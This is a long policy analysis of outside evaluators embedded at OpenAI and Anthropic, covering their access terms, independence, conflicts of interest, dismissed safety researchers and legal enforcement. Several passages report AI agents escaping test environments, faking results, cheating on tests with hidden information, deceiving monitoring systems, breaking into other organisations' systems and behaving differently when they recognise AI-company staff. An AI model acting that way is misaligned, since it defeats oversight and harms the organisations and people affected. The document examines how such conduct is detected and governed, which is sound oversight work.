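Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will test four claims: that training doesn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is a good design because evidence could disprove each claim.

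METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It will have access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), records of the model's attempts and alerts from the monitoring software. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring software again. But the company acknowledged in a footnote that the work on alignment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

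Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms published by an outside evaluator. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

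Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of them. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection. The table omits Goodfire because the public terms of its agreement are too vague to compare.

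| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear |
| Length | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
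| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture, at least in part | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | What OpenAI declines to add |
| Approval of evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before others discuss anything of substance | Unclear | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
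| Redaction right | Narrow categories; METR may object in public | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Escalation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | Unclear | One report, on released models only |

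METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because METR can look across the company without waiting for Anthropic to select each document. OpenAI's pilots examine some systems in more depth than earlier tests did, but each covers a small part of the company. None of these arrangements could rule out deliberate deception, since the evaluators still have to trust that the systems they see are the ones that matter.

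The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most restrictive term in the table. Transluce will test at least one such model but can report publicly only on released ones. METR's main finding at Anthropic depended partly on unreleased models, so METR could not have published the same estimate under Transluce's terms. The ban also covers the stage of development at which Apollo Research thinks the Hugging Face incident arose. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and could act on them, but the public wouldn't know which findings the committee had ignored.

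### Talking to employees

Engineers may know things that no document records, such as that a test was rushed or that a colleague objected to a release. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

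That rule could discourage the employees with the most to report. An engineer who wants to tell an evaluator about a hidden problem must first let her employer know they are talking. Many of Boeing's certifying employees were afraid to report pressure, and there is no evidence that AI engineers would be less afraid. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, let garment workers report dangers to the inspector in confidence.

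Under a second rule, Apollo Research can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or independent evidence supports it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring software was switched off for a weekend. Apollo Research could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or the logs showed a gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo Research couldn't access the logs, Apollo Research could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

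This second rule is easier to defend, because employees misremember things and an evaluator who prints a rumour can harm a company unfairly. The rule works reasonably well as long as the evaluator can look for evidence herself, but when the company controls access to the logs, the rule lets it block publication.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. But METR's October proposal for private staff interviews would protect employees better, because the company would not learn who said what.

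### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, after the pledges but before either company had settled its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators. The letter sets five conditions:

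1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and no significant commercial business with the company they assess. No reward should depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should have direct contact with the company's board, and redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests.
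4. Companies should not be able to retaliate through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the highly privileged employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting the fifth condition. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly also helps meet the third, although the announced terms don't require redactions to expire. Anthropic's other arrangements fall further short. SecureBio lacks editorial control as long as it needs approval to publish, and Faculty's parent company runs a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

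OpenAI does better on the second condition because it has brought in four organisations at once. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the board committee, as the third condition requires. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than critical interests, and the letter contains nothing like the ban on results about internal-only models. The fourth condition seems to have received the least attention. Transluce's published terms, the fullest available, include no protection against retaliation.

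The letter recommends an existing standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write down such conditions. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. Readers can compare a report that follows AEF-1 in this way with others and see where its terms were weaker, although following the standard doesn't guarantee that the agreement was good.

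### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Critics say the pilots fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators could learn from those messages what staff tell one another when they aren't writing for an audience.

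Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues more broadly that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. This criticism applies more to Transluce, which must ask for anything extra, than to METR, which can choose its own questions within the training run.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This may be true, but an evaluator who can open only the files on a list has less access than employees normally have.

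Transluce is probably the best source on this, since it has no obvious reason to play down its own project. It says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. On the terms announced in November, then, OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. It could still do so later, since it and Transluce have agreed to a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

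Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches much the same verdict. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to act, but notes that the company linked the pilots to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, which he fears it may be abandoning. The Accord is easier to satisfy because it asks only for an outside check of a company's controls, and Apollo Research and METR will examine some of those.

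### Why companies keep evidence secret

Evaluators need some of the information that AI companies most want to protect. A description of how a model learned a dangerous skill may help a competitor train a better model. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help rivals go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

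The argument is plausible, and it applies even if Anthropic's motives are entirely commercial. But it would justify hiding almost any detailed evidence of rapid progress, which the public needs to judge whether progress is too fast. Outsiders can't see what was redacted, so they can't tell whether a redaction protects the world or Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted audits to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. Transluce's agreement includes the board but no regulator. The board committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it still belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it is a poor judge of whether the company has hidden too much. A regulator or a second evaluator could compare the two versions and report whether the redactions changed the overall impression, without revealing what was redacted.

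### Other companies, and the first reports

The chief executives of Google DeepMind and xAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, also publicly supported embedded evaluators in September. But as of early December 2026, Google, xAI and Meta do not appear to have announced any. All three signed the White House Accord, which requires them to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Accord does not require anyone to work inside the company, so hiring an auditor who reviews documents off-site would meet that requirement.

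No outside evaluator embedded at an AI company seems to have published a report from that work yet. METR is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo Research has promised two reports but given no public date for them.

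## How independent are AI evaluators of the companies they inspect?

An evaluator with the right to read a company's records and publish its findings can still go easy on the company. The evaluator may need the company's goodwill to inspect it again, its staff may have friends there, or its donors may own shares in the company. In the autumn of 2026, two critics argued that ties like these disqualify the evaluators that AI companies have chosen. Both show that the ties exist, but neither gives an example of a finding that a tie changed. Such examples are hard to find because outsiders can't easily tell a softened finding from an honest one.

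### Fees, free tokens and office space

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

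Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the company it evaluates to pay the market rate, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on established industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from accepting pay that depends on its results, or other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from that evaluation. The ban on pay tied to results solves only the most obvious problem, because evaluators could still lose future work by reporting bad results, as Gujarat's auditors knew.

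*We are committed to transparency* says that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual revenue and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. The cap limits how much revenue FAR.AI can lose by offending a client. However, a client can influence an evaluator even when it supplies little of the evaluator's revenue. The auditor Arthur Andersen gave way to Enron, which supplied less than 1% of its revenue.

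| Evaluator | Fees from the companies it assesses | What else it accepts from them | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Free tokens; laptops and office space at Anthropic | No donations from frontier-company employees; disclosure of conflicts it can't remove |
| Apollo Research | Generally the market rate | No other grants or investments | No pay tied to results; staff with a financial interest step aside |
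| Transluce | None for its OpenAI pilot | Computing, devices and temporary workspace | Disclosure of the pilot's terms |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of its revenue, from all for-profit developers together | Unclear | Refusal of contracts that restrict publication |

It is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic pays SecureBio and Faculty.

The free tokens are worth more than the office space. AI companies bill customers by the token, a unit of text, and METR acknowledges receiving a "significant" amount. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and thinks METR's could sell for many millions of dollars.

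How much free tokens from AI companies affect METR's independence depends on how METR uses them. Tokens used to test a company's model are part of the cost of inspecting it. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes those tokens closer to a gift. With $71 million in new donations, METR could probably afford to buy the tokens for its own work, and it could publish the value of the free tokens it still accepts.

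### Donors who own part of an AI company

An evaluator's donors can also have a stake in the company it inspects. Gyges traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, an American research institute. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but says he can't prove it.

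Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR's donation rule, as stated on its website, excludes gifts from an Anthropic engineer who owns a few shares but not from an investor who owns many. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) expects defenders to reply that some of these investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That would remove the personal gain, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose. The issue is more pressing now that Anthropic has filed to go public, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

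It is unclear which way these donors would push an evaluator. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and they give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. That fear might lead them to prefer alarming findings, though their investments might lead them to prefer reassuring ones. They may well have more influence on which dangers METR studies than on what it concludes about a particular company.

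### Why an unpaid evaluator can still fear the company

Access dependence is an evaluator's reliance on a company's goodwill for future access, even if the company pays it nothing. In the earlier model, an inspector who reports a fault loses a client worth *V* with probability *p*. For METR, *V* is the chance to study models and records that few outsiders can see, rather than a fee. That access probably also helps METR attract donors and staff.

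Lost access could be harder to replace than a lost fee. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for a similar one, but of the five developers with which METR has piloted risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), only Anthropic has so far given it employee-like access.

Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can end their access if they "don't play nice", whereas no company can opt out of oversight that the law requires. He calls this the least of his objections, but it is probably the strongest, because METR can't fix the problem itself. It can sell its shares, refuse gifts and disclose its friendships, but it can't give itself a right to continued access.

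In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had done that work under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found and no formal expectation that its results would affect a release. METR's terms at Anthropic are now much better because it can publish without approval, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

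Two things make expulsion less likely. Anthropic publicly promised embedded evaluators, so ending METR's access after a critical report would look bad. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a company that dismissed METR would have trouble finding an equally skilled replacement. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR itself struggles to hire enough researchers despite its money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

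A company can penalize an evaluator without expelling it, by allowing two days instead of six for the next investigation or by sending the most interesting work to an evaluator it finds easier to deal with. OpenAI, for example, already has four evaluators to choose from.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have suffered much for its criticism. Less than two months after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. OpenAI's agreement was narrower than METR had proposed, though there is no evidence that the report was the reason. Both companies were also under intense public scrutiny at the time, and they might tolerate criticism less when that scrutiny eases.

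### Former colleagues, friends and future employers

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. METR's staff include people who came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outsider should develop the tests, and that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Her former job ties her to OpenAI, but her account gives little reason to think she would go easy on it.

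Current friendships are a greater concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He thinks that standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

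Embedding auditors in AI companies will create more friendships between auditors and staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

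Yet Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He wants audit teams to have an expert for every role on the development team. Many people with that expertise learned it at an AI company, so an evaluator can't have this knowledge without some ties to AI companies. It could limit the damage to its independence by having embedded staff collect the evidence and colleagues who have never met the company's employees draft the conclusions.

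Evaluators may also hope to work for the company they inspect. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) describes AI companies hiring outside economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times what a typical American professor earns in fields such as economics or philosophy. Evaluators on nonprofit salaries presumably notice such offers too. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that hopes of a bank job made state examiners lenient, but the pay gap between evaluators and AI company staff may be larger than the one between examiners and bankers.

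Apollo Research's published norms include no cooling-off period like the one for financial auditors, but Apollo says they are only part of its policy.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and then judge whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test is a good way to assess the appearance of independence, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would be cheap and would let an actual outsider make the judgment.

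Transluce must submit the staff it embeds at OpenAI for approval, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. OpenAI has good reason to keep out someone with shares in a rival, but it could use the same power to reject a researcher who had criticised it.

The evaluators also have ties to one another. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and METR's website now lists him among its technical staff. If a company hires several evaluators who share donors, friends and training, they may all miss the same problems.

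### Evaluators with something else to sell

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, could one day make its owners far more money by being acquired than by inspecting AI companies. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

Even a rejected acquisition offer can affect an inspector's incentives. Suppose Goodfire's owners think a harsh report would lower the chance of a future $5 billion sale by 0.1 percentage points. The report would then cost them $5 million on average, more than many audits would earn. But owners who have just rejected such an offer may care about more than money.

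Faculty has a more ordinary conflict of interest because Accenture does other business with Anthropic. Rules like those that limit what financial auditors may sell to their clients would address it. Apollo Research has made a start by refusing investments from companies it evaluates.

### Using a company's AI to inspect the company

Evaluators now also depend on AI companies for their tools, such as the AI agents that helped METR and Redwood analyse the Hugging Face attack. METR doesn't build its own models capable of this work, and it receives tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An investigator inside OpenAI may have little choice but to use OpenAI's models, since using another company's would expose OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor.

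An inspector who uses a company's own AI model to decide which of 70,000 messages deserve attention will find it hard to check the model's choices. The model may overlook misconduct by copies of itself, or share a weakness with the model under investigation. It may also behave differently depending on who is using it. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models adapted their behavior on the same tasks to the person they thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with AI company employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. He told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

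The evaluator can still test the tool. She can mix fake messages describing misconduct in with the real ones and count how many the tool finds. She can also remove names and other clues that the model could use to identify whose records it is reading.

Another check is to run two models from different developers on the same records. Suppose people confirm 60 of the incidents model A flagged and 50 of those model B flagged, and both models flagged 40 of these confirmed incidents. Model A found 40 of model B's 50, or 80%. If it found the same share of all incidents, there are 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 in total. Together the two models found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so they missed about five.

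This calculation assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of message, as could easily happen if they were trained similarly, the true number of missed incidents is higher than five. Planted messages help reveal what both models overlook, but only for the kinds of messages the evaluator thinks to plant.

Transluce wants to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies by building open-source AI tools for oversight. It argues on its fundraising page that publicly checked tools would reduce conflicts of interest. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce use some of its own tools during the pilot. Outsiders can inspect open-source tools, unlike a company's private model, but this only helps if someone does inspect them.

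### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

In a post on 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

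Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called OpenAI's reasons a pretext.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish its evidence and said it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street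 Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

Both accounts could be partly true. A person whose job is to brief outside investigators regularly handles sensitive information and could easily mishandle it where the rules are unclear. A company could also use such a mistake as an excuse to get rid of a critic. The public evidence doesn't settle what happened. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, among others. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential details.

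The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so her safest choice is to say little. METR could then learn less on its next visit, even if its contract gives it more access. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling employees in writing what they may say to an evaluator.

Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed METR as an assessor the following month.

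### How well the two critiques hold up

Bak-Coleman's argument is mostly about independence in appearance. He describes a pattern among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum: billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and oil investors funded the groups that inspected them. Most readers would distrust those groups, and many would also trust METR somewhat less after learning about its office and donors, which makes this a real conflict by METR's own test.

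His approach doesn't distinguish well between strong and weak ties. He deliberately ignores individual motives and looks only at structure, so he treats a researcher who left OpenAI because she disagreed with it much like one who still owns its shares. He also says little about the possibility that donors who fear AI could push evaluators towards harsher findings.

Gyges makes a stronger claim, that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He objects to its size as well as its ties and its revocable access. He estimates that METR has about 35 employees and suspects that very few of them work on evaluations. He exaggerates, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. But six people can examine only a small part of a company with thousands of employees.

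Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Those terms give METR more influence than he expected, though it still can't order Anthropic to do anything. He also calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervision a "malicious lie". The comparison is misleading because METR has none of a bank supervisor's legal powers, but Gyges offers no evidence that Amodei meant to deceive.

Neither critic has the kind of evidence that would show a company's ties to an evaluator changing a finding. Such evidence existed in Gujarat, where re-inspectors measured the same chimneys, and at Brumadinho, where investigators obtained the engineers' emails. For AI, a company could give the same records to two teams, one with close ties to it and one without, and let both publish their conclusions. A consistent gap between the conclusions of such teams would suggest that ties matter, if the teams were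 equally skilled.

### Findings the companies would not have chosen

Without such a test, the best available evidence of independence is whether evaluators publish findings that companies would rather keep quiet. METR has done so several times. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or faking results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR also found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information (Business Standard).

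These findings were embarrassing, but they may not have hurt the companies much. The 44 incidents came from several developers, so no single one stood out, and the companies had approved the non-public details. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was more damaging. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. But OpenAI had already admitted the attack, and suppressing the details might have looked worse than publishing them.

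METR's work on Anthropic in November is better evidence of independence. METR reported the company's acceleration while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may have welcomed the news, though, and ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold were less convenient for the company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the formal review and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have "already been crossed". An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say this in public.

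The November result is also evidence against the theory that worried donors push METR towards alarming conclusions. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team evidently changed its view when it saw the data.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have tended to be polite. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly and suggested further analysis in some places. Its November review raised doubts but also accepted that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would write such reviews if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator that was afraid of losing its access.

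All of these examples come from METR, which has received large donations and takes no fees for its assessments, so they are weak evidence about evaluators that charge the companies they assess or hope to sell them something else. METR also did not conclude in any of these reports that a company should withhold a model it was about to release. That finding would harm a company the most, so it would be the hardest test of an evaluator's independence.

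## What follows when a company fails an inspection or an inspector gets it wrong?

An evaluator who concludes that a company should withhold a model may be free to say so publicly, but she can't make the company act on it. The White House Accord sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit, or for an auditor who passes a company that should have failed. Other laws fill part of this gap. Regulators can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise, a few new laws require outside checks, and people harmed by a faulty product have sued the firm that certified its maker.

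### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A promise can become a contract if the company makes it in exchange for something. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. As part of the clearance, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review each model's safety (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying a POLITICO report). The brands in Bangladesh also signed a contract, which let unions take them to arbitration. The White House Accord probably isn't a contract, since the companies received nothing definite in return for signing and even House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*,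 2026).

Consumer-protection law can apply to a company's promise even if the promise isn't in a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Most states have similar laws.

Regulators can most easily challenge false statements about a company's current practices. For example, if a company's website says that staff review every monitoring alert within an hour, a regulator could check the logs and find that nobody reviewed alerts at weekends. A promise to pause development if safeguards prove inadequate would be harder to challenge, because the regulator would normally have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. A company that openly withdraws such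 a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, leaves a regulator little basis for a challenge.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead it obtains an order, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. The settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. The new settlement let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what Facebook's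 managers said.

A statute can also require a company to follow its own published policy. According to DLA Piper (2026), laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the duty in Illinois begins in 2028. If a company wrote the Accord's four layers into its framework, these states could penalise it for ignoring them.

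Such a law makes precise promises riskier for the company. A company that promises its trustees fourteen days to review a policy change breaks the law if it gives them ten, while one that promises only "consultation" probably doesn't. The company can also change the policy. In Illinois it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

Companies that break the Accord therefore face legal risk mainly under consumer law, and mostly once they claim to have complied. A company that hires no auditor by 31 December will have broken a promise, but a regulator would still have to show that the promise misled consumers. The case would be much simpler if the company had falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

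### The FTC investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for information. The demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

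The commission is investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts but has not announced a finding against either company. It also plans to subpoena other organisations. Press reports do not name them, but METR and other evaluators hold evidence that would interest the commission. An evaluator that promised a company confidentiality might still have to hand over records, and companies may consider that before giving another evaluator access.

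### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement.

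Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). His complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with models that, he says, cheat on tasks and deceive the systems meant to monitor them. It also describes more than 80 occasions, reported by OpenAI itself, on which the company lost control of agents during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

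OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson cited its stronger safeguards and the detailed technical and independent reports it had published, and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on these claims.

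The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for every person who received it. With a million recipients, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion. A court order to change its practices might matter more to OpenAI than either penalty, because it could make some of the company's safety promises legally binding.

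The suit could also discourage companies from cooperating with outside investigators. OpenAI cites the independent reports as evidence of good conduct, but they also help the state describe what went wrong. For example, the complaint's figure for how many agents took part in the attack matches the one METR published in August. A company that expects a lawsuit may let investigators see less, or insist on a broader right to redact. Regulators could reduce this effect by seeking smaller penalties from companies that disclose their own failures.

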